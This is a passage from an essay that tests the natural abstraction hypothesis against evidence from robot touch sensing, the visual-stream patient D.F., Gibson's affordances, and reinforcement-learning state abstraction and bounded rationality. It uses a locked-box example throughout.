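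| | yes | 30 of 60 (50%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Insert a plug | no | 9 of 60 (15%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| | yes | 20 of 60 (33%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Wipe a whiteboard | no | 13 of 60 (22%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| | yes | 28 of 60 (47%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |

Touch added nothing with the rigid block, and the gains with the sponge and the tight space were too small to rule out chance. For these tasks, the cameras provided about as much information as the policy could use. The bag is the other extreme, because its sides hide the marker and the grip on it. The straw falls in between, since touch added 22 percentage points even though the hole is in plain view.

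The wrist camera also brings the observer closer. Without touch, it raised success by 18 to 28 percentage points on the last three tasks. It also reduced the gain from adding touch, so the two sources seem to provide some of the same information. Touch without the wrist camera did better than the wrist camera without touch on all three tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant for the plug. These results come from one robot and one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold for other robots.

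Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a policy that received touch readings and also learned to predict future ones succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts over five tasks, with ten attempts at each. The rate was 42 per cent without the prediction and 26 per cent without either prediction or touch input. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a policy had to pick up a transparent tube. When it missed, it tried again if it had touch readings. Without them it did nothing until time ran out, because its camera images didn't show clearly enough that the gripper was empty. On the other tasks it tried again with or without touch readings.

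One simulated experiment supports premise 3 more than the other experiments do. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes policies that act by sight alone but can start training from a network that has learned from both sight and touch. Starting from this network instead of one trained on sight alone raised success at lifting a can from 60 to 76 per cent, but success on a task with a bottle stayed at 37 per cent. The policy had no touch input while it lifted the can, so the information that helped it must have been in the images. Some of the value of touch may therefore lie in learning which visible signs predict what will happen on contact.

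### Patient D.F. and the slot

These measurements do not show that close-range detail enters anyone's concepts. A defender of premise 3 can accept them all and reply that concepts summarise the information that reaches distant observers, while the systems that control movement deal with the rest. This reply fits well with the finding that people corrected slips without noticing them.

In 1992, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed a broadly similar division between two pathways that leave the brain's early visual areas. In their hypothesis, the ventral stream, which runs towards the inferotemporal cortex, serves recognition and conscious perception, while the dorsal stream, which runs towards the posterior parietal cortex, guides actions such as reaching and grasping.

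Their best-known evidence comes from a woman called D.F., who suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, at age 34. She could still see colours and textures but could no longer recognise objects by their shape. The review *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes how Milner and colleagues showed her a disc with a large slot in it, set at a different angle each time. Her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the actual angle. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved. In a later version, she could not hold a plaque at the slot's angle while keeping her arm still, but she could put the same plaque through the slot accurately.

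She did much the same with blocks of different widths. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, she did no better than chance. But when she reached to pick it up, the gap between her finger and thumb varied with its width before she touched it (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014, *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*).

Other researchers have since disputed how cleanly D.F.'s case separates perception from action. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new control participants and found that her posting was slightly but significantly worse than theirs. She also chose poorer places to grip irregular, pebble-like shapes. Her deficit was still far larger when she judged shapes than when she acted on them. But brain scans also show damage in her dorsal stream, and she points badly at targets away from the centre of her gaze, so neither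 pathway is fully intact.

Thomas Schenk raised a more fundamental objection. He used a mirror to show D.F. a block where there was nothing to touch, and her grip no longer varied with the block's width. He concluded that her grasping normally relies on touch from earlier attempts to make up for her poor sight. Whitwell and his co-authors, two of whom proposed the original hypothesis, reply that people with nothing to touch stop grasping and start pretending to grasp, which D.F. can't do from sight. Healthy participants' grips in the mirror task resembled their deliberate estimates of width, which supports the reply. On either account, D.F. grasped objects using information about width that she could not report, which is enough for the defence of premise 3.

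The case helps the defence less than it seems to, because anyone with normal sight can see the angle of a slot from across a room, so it isn't close-range detail. D.F. lost the ability to report the angle but largely kept the ability to act on it. Her case is good evidence that people can guide their hands with information they can't report, but it is no evidence that the brain reserves information that reaches distant observers for concepts and close-range detail for movement.

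### When a signal becomes a concept

The defence needs a test for concepts that doesn't mention distance. Otherwise its supporters could relabel every close-range detail as mere control. A control signal adjusts one kind of movement, so a reasonable test is what else the agent can do with the information. Information belongs to a concept if the agent can also recall it when the thing has gone, recognise it in new things, draw conclusions from it or explain it to someone else.

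By this test, the width of a block was only a control signal for D.F. When experimenters showed her a block, took it away and asked her to mime picking it up two seconds later, her grip no longer matched its width. Healthy people can still match it after 30 seconds. When she mimed picking up imaginary fruit, she opened her hand wider for an orange than for a strawberry, so she still had concepts of those fruits and their sizes. Control alone also has practical limits, as *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* reports that she grasped objects well but was poor at choosing the best part to hold for using them.

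The memory behind a normal grip is harder to classify. Johansson and Westling had two people lift an object alternately with a normal left hand and a numb right hand. The more slippery the surface under the left hand, the harder the right hand then gripped relative to the load, although the surface under the right hand never changed. The information outlasted the first lift and passed from one hand to the other, but this still looks like control because the information only adjusted another grip.

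A person's understanding of an object can also set their automatic control of grip. When silk slipped through their numb fingers, participants noticed, thought about how firmly they were gripping, and deliberately squeezed harder on the next attempts. Because they had understood that the silk was slippery, they kept roughly the same stronger grip on later lifts without any apparent attention.

"Slippery" is one of several ordinary words for what people feel with their fingers. Fehlberg and Bennewitz (2026), in *Tactile perception of roughness, texture, and friction on compliant surfaces*, note that researchers first sorted people's descriptions of surfaces along three dimensions (rough to smooth, soft to hard, sticky to slippery) and later added two more. The similarity ratings in *Feeling Small* fell along two dimensions that tracked the spacing of the ridges and the friction on the finger.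 The science writer Philip Ball points out that these resemble rough to smooth and sticky to slippery. People can notice even a difference of one layer of molecules, since participants in Carpenter, Dhong and colleagues (2018), *Human ability to discriminate surface chemistry by touch*, read letters by touch from patterns in such a layer.

Trades have more exact concepts of this kind. When someone sharpens a knife on one side, the stone eventually pushes a thin lip of metal, the burr, over to the other. It is often easier to feel than to see. A sharpener who feels it concludes that the bevel now reaches the edge, turns the blade over, and can tell an apprentice to do the same with a different knife. The concept of a burr therefore passes every part of the test. So do a joiner's concept of grain, which says which way to plane a board without tearing it, and a printer's concept of tackiness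 in ink. Scientists also form such concepts. Derkaloustian and colleagues use "stiction spike" for the moment when a stuck finger jumps free, an event that happens only in contact.

Wentworth's later definition covers information that many separate parts of a system share, so it can include several of these properties. A person can usually tell the grain of one patch of a board from the patch next to it, and any drop of the ink is as tacky as the rest. As with the gear, though, a person may still have to handle the material to find out.

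Tolerance doesn't fit even this broader definition. In engineering, it is how far a part may acceptably differ from its intended size. A steel rod 20 millimetres thick may have to be accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre to turn in a bearing, but only to half a millimetre to hold up a curtain. An inspector can learn everything about the steel, at any distance, without learning which tolerance applies, because that depends on what someone wants to do with the rod.

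## Affordances: perceiving what can be done

Whether a rod is accurate enough depends on what someone uses it for, and many other facts about objects depend on who is dealing with them. A kitchen stool is a seat for an adult and more like a table for a toddler. The American psychologist James J. Gibson thought that animals notice such facts before they notice an object's shape or colour. He published the idea as an essay in 1977 and as a chapter of his last book in 1979. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson calls these facts affordances, a noun he made from the verb "to afford". A thing's affordances are what it offers an animal, for good or ill.

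Affordances raise a difficulty for premise 3 because two minds with different bodies may sort the world differently even when they receive the same information. In the locked box case, the difficulty was that the agent needed a detail that never reached distant observers.

### Seats, postboxes and sheets of glass

Gibson's basic example is the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. We can measure slope and stiffness in standard units, but whether a surface gives support also depends on which animal stands on it. A pond supports a water bug but not a cow. A person can sit on a surface with these four properties if it is also knee-high, whatever its colour, and knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult. A hand can grasp an object only if two opposite sides are closer together than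 the hand can span, so Gibson says that a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

Gibson held that affordances depend on the animal's body but not on what it wants. In his view, a postbox always affords posting to anyone who writes letters and lives where there is a postal service, and having a letter to post only affects how much attention the person pays to it. The earlier psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox invites someone to use it only when that person has a letter to post. On Gibson's account, affordances differ from decision-relevant information, which changes with the agent's wants. A passer-by with no interest in what is inside can still open a left-notched lock with the brass key, although the side of the notch makes no difference to what that passer-by should do.

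Affordances are less obviously concepts. Gibson says that people can perceive what they can do with a thing without classifying or naming it. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and he thinks the names don't matter. According to *An Affordance-Based Approach to the Origins of Concepts*, ecological psychology, which he helped to found, explains perception without inner representations. But Gibson also writes that everyone over the age of six knows what a postbox is for and where the nearest one is. They know this with no postbox in sight, so their knowledge passes the test that D.F.'s grip failed. Someone who can also recognise a foreign postbox and explain it to a visitor has a concept of a postbox by any ordinary standard.

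His boldest claim is that animals perceive directly what they can do. He held that the light reaching the eye already contains the information that specifies an affordance, and that an observer picks this up without first registering shape and colour and then working out a use. Much of this fits Wentworth's view, because light crosses rooms and valleys, and the information in it is available to any observer who stands in the right place with the right eyes.

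Some of Gibson's own examples show where light is not enough. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built a "visual cliff", a sturdy sheet of plate glass that extends over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture onto it. They could feel that it was solid, but they saw a drop. An adult may also mistake a closed glass door for an open doorway and get hurt. Gibson also mentions a nettle leaf that looks harmless, acid that someone mistakes for water, and the electric shock in a radio cabinet. In these cases contact reveals what sight missed, usually too late to help.

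### Where an affordance belongs

Gibson wrote that an affordance is neither an objective nor a subjective property, "or it is both if you like". His followers had to work out what this meant, and *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blog post that rereads the chapter, notes that they still argue about what affordances are.

Michael Turvey defined affordances as dispositional properties of the environment. Salt is soluble even while it sits dry in a jar, because it would dissolve if it were put in water. In the same sense, a step is climbable even when nobody is near it. Dispositions come in pairs, so the salt's solubility is paired with water's power to dissolve it, and the step's climbability with somebody's power to climb it.

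Thomas Stoffregen argued that dispositions are a weak basis for defining affordances and that Turvey's definition may make it hard to explain how anyone perceives an affordance directly. In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), he treats affordances as properties of the animal and its surroundings together, much as being a matching pair is a property of two gloves together rather than of either glove alone.

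Also in 2003, Anthony Chemero defined affordances as relations between features of the surroundings and an animal's abilities. Abilities depend on more than body measurements, so a tall person with an injured knee may be unable to climb a step well within reach of their legs.

The choice between these definitions matters little for the argument about distance. Turvey's definition allows a list of facts about the step to include climbability, but the list has to say which bodies can climb it. Under the other two definitions, no description of the step alone could include climbability. Under all three, someone who wants to know whether Ann can climb the step needs the same information about the step and about Ann. Chemero's definition is the most useful reminder of how much the information about Ann can include.

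### Stairs and legs

Whether a person can climb a stair is an affordance that can be measured. In *Perceiving affordances* (1984), Warren described three experiments that varied the height of a stair's riser, the vertical part of the step, relative to the climber's leg length. A biomechanical model predicted the height at which a stair would become unclimbable, and measurements of the energy people used while climbing predicted the height that would be easiest for them. People could judge both heights by sight. They placed the boundary between climbable and unclimbable stairs where the model did, and they preferred the riser that took the least energy to climb.

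The boundary came at 88 per cent of leg length, according to *Climbability*, a short web summary of this research. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height. (*Climbability* describes the task as judging whether one could sit on a surface, but Warren's subject was stairs.)

With that figure, someone whose legs are 70 centimetres long should judge risers climbable up to about 62 centimetres, and someone with 90-centimetre legs up to about 79. Both can climb a 50-centimetre riser, and neither can climb one of 90. They disagree about a 70-centimetre riser, and each is right. The category "climbable" has different members for the two of them, even though both apply the same rule:

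R/L ≤ 0.88

where R is the height of the riser and L the length of the leg. If the two settled on a single list of climbable stairs, it would be wrong for one of them about every riser between 62 and 79 centimetres.

So whether they share a concept depends on whether a concept is the rule or the sorting it produces. The argument from distance concerns summaries of the thing itself, written f(X) earlier, but "climbable" is a function of both X and L, and L describes the climber. Two distant observers could have perfect information about a staircase and still have no reason to sort it the same way until they knew who would climb it.

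The 88 per cent figure is good evidence that people judge stairs relative to their own bodies, but weaker evidence that one number describes everybody. Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out that researchers define such critical points in very different ways, which makes studies hard to compare. Some look for a physical limit, such as the smallest doorway a person can get through, while others look for a change in behaviour, such as the highest barrier that makes people duck. A cautious walker may duck under a barrier that would have cleared their head, so the two measures can differ. Later researchers have also added other variables to Warren's ratio.

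### The same idea for a planning agent

In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) define affordances mathematically for agents that learn by trial and error. They use the standard model of such an agent, a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

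They then add an *intent* for each action, written I_a. For every state, it specifies the distribution over next states that the action is meant to bring about. The action achieves its intent in state s, to within a margin ε, if

d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the intended and actual outcomes have the same distribution and 1 when the distributions don't overlap at all. The affordances are all the state-action pairs that meet this condition.

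In a square room of 25 tiles, an agent that can step in four directions has 100 state-action pairs. If the intent is to change position, 20 of the pairs fail because they run into a wall, and the other 80 are affordances. If the intent is to move left, only 20 pairs qualify, namely "step left" from every tile that isn't against the left-hand wall. If the floor is slippery, so that one step in ten leaves the agent where it was, the distance between intended and actual outcomes is 0.1. The room still affords the same moves if the margin ε is 0.1 or slightly more, but it affords none if ε is smaller.

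This definition agrees with Gibson rather than Koffka, because its condition doesn't include reward. Khetarpal and colleagues write that a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone with an upset stomach who would be worse off for drinking it. The definition also fits the locked box. If the intent is to open the lock, the affordances are the brass key with a left notch and the steel key with a right notch. An agent can know that whole relation and still pick the wrong key, because the formula defines an affordance without explaining how an agent perceives one.

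The payoff comes in planning. A standard planning method, value iteration, repeatedly recalculates how good each state is:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In each round, the agent has to consider every action in every state. If it treats state-action pairs that are not affordances as impossible, it can skip them. In the 25-tile room this removes only a fifth of the work. In a workshop where a robot has a thousand possible movements and only ten accomplish anything at a given moment, it would remove 99 per cent. The agent also has less to learn, because it needs to predict outcomes only for the remaining pairs. Khetarpal and colleagues call a model limited to these pairs a partial model.

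An agent can save even more by planning as if every action did exactly what it was meant to do, with I_a in place of the true transition rule. The paper proves that the agent then loses at most

2εγR_max / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible plan, where R_max is the largest reward available in one step and ε is the worst mismatch anywhere. This guarantee is quite weak. With γ at 0.9 and R_max at 1, no plan can earn more than 10 in total. A worst mismatch of 0.01 limits the loss to 1.8. At about 0.056 the limit reaches 10, and the theorem no longer rules anything out. The actual loss could be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

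A second bound covers agents that have to estimate the transition rule from data. One term depends on ε, and another grows with the number of affordances and shrinks as data accumulate. With few observations, an agent does better with a small set of actions because it can't estimate many outcomes well, and more data justify a larger set. Ignoring actions also saves work, but it can leave out a useful one. In a test on a small grid where moves sometimes failed, an agent that could consider every pair planned almost optimally at every failure rate. When Khetarpal and colleagues required closer agreement between intent and outcome, fewer pairs qualified and the losses grew, although not evenly.

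Affordances are for predicting as well as acting, since the partial model consists entirely of predictions about what will happen if the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation. They therefore fit a theory on which concepts exist to predict things, but they change what is predicted. Wentworth's summaries predict whatever lies many steps away, whereas the target of a partial model depends on the intents, which Khetarpal and colleagues allow to come from a designer, a person, a planner or the agent's own learning. Two agents in the same room with different intents will build different partial models, and nothing in the mathematics leads them towards the same intents.

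### The shoe and the snail

In *How direct is visual perception?*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) defend the view that perception involves inference, against Gibson's claim that people perceive affordances directly. On Gibson's theory, to perceive something is to pick up an "invariant", a property that stays the same across all the cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this explains nothing unless Gibson limits what can count as an invariant. Without a limit, one can "explain" any feat of perception by saying that the perceiver picked up the relevant property. People recognise a shoe by picking up the property of being a shoe, and the art expert Bernard Berenson recognised a genuine Leonardo at a glance by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

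Fodor and Pylyshyn consider several limits that Gibson might accept and find them all inadequate. The most promising limit allows only properties that appear in scientific laws about how objects structure light. Laws support predictions about new cases. Having seen many mammals with hearts, we can expect the next one to have a heart. In 1981 every mammal anyone had seen was also born before 1982, but that was no reason to expect that no mammal would be born in 1983. Fodor and Pylyshyn think most affordances are more like being born before 1982 than like having a heart. They see no law about the light that comes from edible things as a class, or from writing implements. Edible things often have a characteristic shape or colour, and laws do connect shape and colour with light, so people could see those and infer that the thing is good to eat, but Gibson wanted to replace the theory that perception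 works by such inference.

Mistakes make the problem worse. Someone who walks into a glass door has not perceived an open doorway, because there wasn't one. If direct perception is always correct, Gibson needs a second theory to explain this mistake; otherwise, he has to explain how direct perception went wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain both correct and mistaken cases by the same process of inference. The person inferred an opening from what they saw, and such inferences sometimes fail.

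Turvey and other defenders of Gibson replied the same year. They agreed that the theory needs a limit and proposed using the word "perception" only where a law connects the animal, the light and the affordance. They readily conceded the example of the shoe, saying that "shoe" names a thing with several affordances rather than an affordance itself.

Their main example is the marsh periwinkle, a snail that crawls to a plant stem and climbs it as the tide comes in. They propose two linked laws. The first is that surfaces with a certain look can be climbed in the snail's habitat. Their educated guess is that these surfaces are opaque and vertical, have some minimum height, and fill a certain range of the snail's view. The second is that such surfaces structure light in a way that nothing else in the habitat does. Together, the laws make that pattern of light a reliable sign of something climbable.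 They add that ordinary biological categories can leave out what matters to an animal. Some South African limpets attack one of their predators, a small sea snail, and flee from a starfish, but larger limpets attack both. Which enemies count as attackable therefore depends on the limpet's size as well as the enemy's species.

The reply answers the charge that the proposed laws are empty, since someone could go to a marsh and find them false. It is less successful against the objection that the snail is making an inference. The first law holds only because of what happens to grow in the marsh. If someone planted a row of slippery plastic stalks there, the snails would presumably head for them too. Fodor and Pylyshyn could describe the same arrangement as an inference that evolution built into the snail, and it is hard to think of experiments that would tell the two descriptions apart.

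Both sides agree, though, that light carries information about a surface's visible form, and that this form is a guide to the surface's use in habitats where form and use happen to go together. This is the part that matters for the question of what concepts summarise. In the same way, a box's colour was a guide to the right key only as long as the maker kept painting most left-notched boxes red.

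People may also register affordances they have no use for. In a 1998 experiment, Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis showed people pictures of household objects and asked whether each was upright or upside down. People answered faster with the hand on the same side as the object's handle, although the handle was irrelevant to the question. One explanation is that seeing a handle prepares the nearer hand to grasp it. Another is that the handle makes the picture lopsided, and people generally respond faster on the side that draws their attention. Because of this second explanation, the effect is consistent with Gibson's theory but isn't strong evidence for it.

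### What the body adds

Warren's work on stairs suggests that an affordance is a function of the state of the object and the state of the body. A surveyor across the street can measure the height of a riser, and leg length is a fact about the climber. Anyone who knows both can work out whether the stair is climbable for that person, so the affordance involves no information about the stair beyond what reaches distant observers.

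The height is also more useful to remember. A person who remembers only "I can climb it" can't tell whether a child could. Gibson says that children begin with what things afford them and have to learn what the same things afford other people. A parent who wonders whether a toddler can climb out of a cot needs to know the height of the rail and the length of the toddler's legs, not whether the parent can step over it. In such cases the far-reaching summary is the more basic concept, and Wentworth can accept "climbable" as something each creature derives from it.

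An observer can perceive some affordances without first describing the object and then taking the body into account. Gibson notes that an approaching obstacle fills the view at an explosive rate just before a collision. If the observer approaches a small obstacle of width w at speed v, then at distance z the obstacle takes up an angle of roughly w/z in the view, and that angle grows at the rate wv/z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives z/v, the time left before impact. The observer can therefore get this time from the changing view alone, without knowing the obstacle's size, its distance or the speed of approach. The information arrives from a distance, but it specifies a relation between the obstacle and this particular observer. A second observer standing still beside the path, who is not about to hit the obstacle, does not see it expand in this way.

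So affordances cast doubt on the step from shared information to shared categories, though they are not, in general, a rival source of information. Two climbers can receive the same information, use the same rule and correctly divide the same stairs into different groups. Wentworth could answer that the natural abstractions are the height and the rule, and that the groups are merely what each person does with them. That answer is reasonable for stairs, but it makes "seat", "handle" and "obstacle" look more like summaries for creatures of roughly our size than summaries that any mind would share.

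The answer also depends on whether the relevant properties of the object are visible from afar, and often they aren't. Whether a hand can hold a silk-covered block depends on friction, which a person feels when gripping it. Whether ice will bear a skater may not be clear until the skater puts some weight on it. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its own body can't work out these affordances from the information that reaches a distant observer, because it lacks facts about the block and the ice.

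Information about the body's part in an affordance can be just as local. An observer across the street can see how long a climber's legs are, but only the climber can feel that one knee is about to give way.

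## Abstractions defined by decisions rather than by distance

Gibson deliberately left people's wants out of his definition of affordances, but researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, often include what an agent wants in their definitions of abstractions. Under these definitions, an agent can treat two situations as the same if the difference between them doesn't affect what it should do or how much it stands to gain. The definitions don't depend on how far information travels, so they compete directly with premise 3 as an account of what minds need to know.

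### Five kinds of state abstraction

The definitions use a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A policy π assigns an action to each state. The value Q^π(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent acts optimally after taking a. A state abstraction φ sorts the states into groups, and an agent that uses it knows only which group its current state belongs to.

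*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of abstraction that cover most earlier proposals. They range from one that preserves the whole model of the world to one that preserves only the best action.

| What the abstraction preserves | When it may merge two states | What the agent gives up, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
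| The model | Every action brings the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group | |
| All values | Every action has the same value in both, under any policy that treats merged states alike | Predictions of the next reward and the next group |
| Optimal values | Every action has the same value in both if the agent acts optimally afterwards | The value of policies other than the best |
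| The best action and its value | The same action is best in both and is worth the same | The values of inferior actions, and the guarantee that Q-learning settles |
| The best action only | The same action is best in both | The value of the best action, and the guarantee that planning over the groups gives an optimal policy |

In his lecture slides at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Josiah Hanna notes that the condition in the first row is also called bisimulation.

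The two guarantees come from theorems in the earlier paper, which Walsh, Li and Littman restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every try. With any of the first three abstractions, the estimates settle and lead to an optimal policy. If the agent preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle, because an inferior action can be worth different amounts in the merged states and its estimate is an average that shifts as the agent changes its behaviour. The action with the highest estimate is still the right one in that case, but it may not be if the agent preserves only the best action.

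### One box, two goals

The locked box's colour reaches every distant observer, but the position of its notch doesn't. The box has four possible states: red-left, red-right, blue-left and blue-right. We assume that each is equally likely and that the agent acts once.

Suppose first that the agent sorts boxes by colour. It puts each box in a red bin or a blue bin, and earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each action earns the same in red-left as in red-right, so even the abstraction that preserves the whole model can merge those two states. The best bin is different for a blue box, so even the abstraction that preserves only the best action must keep red and blue apart. All five abstractions therefore give the same two groups. If the agent's goal is instead to open the lock with the brass or the steel key, the same reasoning gives two groups divided by the notch.

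| Goal | Groups the agent needs | Information they share with the colour | Right choices from the colour alone | Right choices from the notch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by colour | {red-left, red-right} and {blue-left, blue-right} | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Open the lock | {red-left, blue-left} and {red-right, blue-right} | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |

The box and the noise around it are the same in both rows, but the decision-relevant abstraction differs. For the sorter, it is the far-reaching summary, while for the agent with the keys, it discards that summary and keeps the bit that distant observers have lost.

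The two definitions also agree when the decision is far from the details. *Why is abstraction useful?*, an online post that defines abstraction by distance, uses the example of a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Someone planning which streets to take in Los Angeles can ignore the route through the Bay Area, except for which highway they took and roughly when they will arrive. That summary works well for planning the Los Angeles streets, but it is useless to the same driver at the first junction in San Francisco.

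Whether an abstraction "preserves the model" depends on the agent's rewards, so the answer can differ between agents. The sorter's model omits the notch, a real feature of the box, because the notch makes no difference to the sorter's rewards. For an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does, one group containing every state of the world would satisfy the definition. The main mathematical difference between the two approaches is that Wentworth's summary has no reward term.

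### When colour matters to the locksmith

The box is so simple that all five abstractions are the same. They differ if colour affects something else about the job of opening the lock. The job pays £100 in every row below except the last.

| What else the colour determines | Abstractions that still merge red with blue |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All five |
| Whether the £100 comes at once or in two halves, with no discount for waiting | All except the one that preserves the model |
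| Whether careless handling after opening would break the contents | Those that preserve optimal values, the best action and its value, or the best action only |
| The size of the fine for jamming the lock | Those that preserve the best action and its value, or the best action only |
| Whether the contents are worth £100 or £20 | Only the one that preserves the best action |

So the colour can matter to an agent even when it doesn't help it choose a key. This supports premise 3 a little. An agent that plans ahead needs to know what things are worth as well as what to do with them, and some features that affect a thing's worth are visible from far away.

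The last row also shows why planning can fail. Suppose a red box worth £100 and a blue one worth £20 stand in separate sheds. Both have left notches, and walking to the red one costs £1 more. An agent that preserves only the best action groups the two boxes together because both need the brass key. That is enough to open either box, but it leaves out what each is worth. When the agent plans which shed to visit, both walks seem to lead to the same place, so it takes the cheaper one and ends up £79 worse off.

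Walsh and colleagues give a slightly richer example. An agent on a grid has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter, and the colour and the counter can each take d values. Two of its actions only raise the colour or the counter, and both carry a penalty. The penalty for raising the counter is always the same, so an abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action can ignore the counter. But the penalty for raising the colour depends on the current colour, so this abstraction must track colour, even though a sensible agent never raises it. The best action depends only on X, and its value depends only on X and Y. If d is 10, there are 100 combinations of colour and counter at each position. Preserving the optimal value of every action reduces these to 10, and preserving only the best action and its value reduces them to one. Keeping only X gives the smallest description, but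 standard planning methods then produce a suboptimal policy.

These five are not the only candidates, since what is safe to ignore depends on the task. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) adds further conditions for using records of one policy to estimate how well another would do.

### A price on every bit

Exact definitions merge less than one might hope, because two real situations are hardly ever worth precisely the same. They also treat detail as free. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, put a price on it. Their agent observes the state of the world W, takes an action A and maximises

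E[U(W, A)] − (1/β) I(W; A)

The first term is the average utility of the agent's actions. In the second, I(W; A) measures how much the action depends on the state, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of information. If the penalty is zero, the agent chooses the best action for each state, but if it is high enough, the agent takes whichever single action works best on average. In between, the agent groups together states in which the same action works tolerably well.

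Engineers call this problem lossy compression. They have to send a picture or recording through a channel that can't carry all of it, so they decide what to throw away.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a shop's system that recommends another product based on which of 13 items a customer has bought. The best specific recommendation for an item yields 3 units of utility. The best-seller from the item's category, such as fruit or computers, yields 2.2, and the best-seller from its broader department (electrical goods or food) yields 1.6.

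A simplified calculation shows how the distinctions disappear. It assumes that all 13 purchases are equally likely, that a best-seller from the wrong department earns nothing, and that the system must use the same level of detail throughout. The last four columns give the utility left after subtracting a penalty for each bit of information the system uses, with a different penalty per bit in each column.

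| What the system distinguishes | Bits | Utility | Price 0.3 | Price 0.5 | Price 0.65 | Price 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 3.70 | 3.00 | **1.89** | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Four categories | 1.99 | 2.20 | 1.60 | **1.21** | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Two departments | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.10 | **0.95** | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | **0.86** |

When the penalty for making distinctions is lowest, the system does best to distinguish every item. As the penalty rises, it does best to ignore first the differences between items, then those between categories and finally those between departments. The full solution in the paper also allows mixtures. At one intermediate penalty, the system recommends by category for most purchases but still makes specific recommendations for three.

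The same method works on the box. Suppose an agent can earn £100 for opening the lock and £10 for sorting the box by colour, and must learn each feature exactly or not at all. A guess is right half the time, so knowing the notch is worth £50 and knowing the colour £5. If a bit costs £3, the agent should learn both. If it costs £20, the agent should learn only the notch. As the price rises, the agent should therefore give up the colour first, even though the colour is all that distant observers have in common. Reversing the payments would reverse the order, so the order depends on the stakes and not on distance.

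In another of the paper's examples, a hunting animal meets others of nine different sizes. Small and medium ones are prey, and large ones are predators. Some hunting patterns work only against small animals of a particular size. When using information is only lightly penalized, the best perceptual system uses about two bits. It tells the small animals apart and separates medium from large, but ignores size differences within the medium and large groups. A sensor that uses the same two bits to measure size as accurately as possible brings less reward. When Genewein and colleagues made the penalty for tailoring actions to what the animal perceives ten times as large, the difference between small and medium also disappeared, leaving two percepts, which they describe as predator and prey.

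The animal can see size from across a field, so this result doesn't depend on close-range detail. The animal receives the same information in every version, and the groups change because the penalty for processing it changes. But Genewein and colleagues wrote the payoffs by hand and built the three size classes into them. The simulation therefore shows that utility can shape categories, but doesn't show that this has happened in any real animal.

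### Lossless and lossy concepts

One reader of Wentworth's 2021 essay on testing the natural abstraction hypothesis had already seen this difficulty, and asked what happens when even the short summary is too long for the mind that has to use it. The best lossy compression depends on a utility function, unlike the best lossless compression, so the concepts people form when they have to discard information may be less unique.

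Two people who make a lossless copy of a song can use the same file, whatever they want it for. If they have room for only a tenth of it, a singer learning the words and a guitarist learning the chords should keep different parts. Wentworth's summary discards most of the information about a thing but keeps all the information it carries about distant places. Like the lossless copy, the summary doesn't depend on what it will be used for, so it needs no utility function. A mind with room for the whole summary could store it and decide later how to use it, but a mind with less room has to choose now, and the theorem gives no basis for that choice.

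How often minds are in the second situation is an empirical question. Anyone can easily handle six numbers for the position of a water bottle, but a busy street contains far more objects than anyone can track, even at six numbers each.

In one of two relevant replies in the discussion, Wentworth pointed out that people can have a concept of a summary that is too long to hold in mind. Nobody can memorise a tree's DNA sequence, but we can still refer to it, reason about it and work out how to measure it. This is right, so limited memory doesn't stop a mind from having a concept. But it doesn't determine which of the many possible summaries a limited mind will form concepts of, and an agent whose choice depends on a summary's content still has to look it up.

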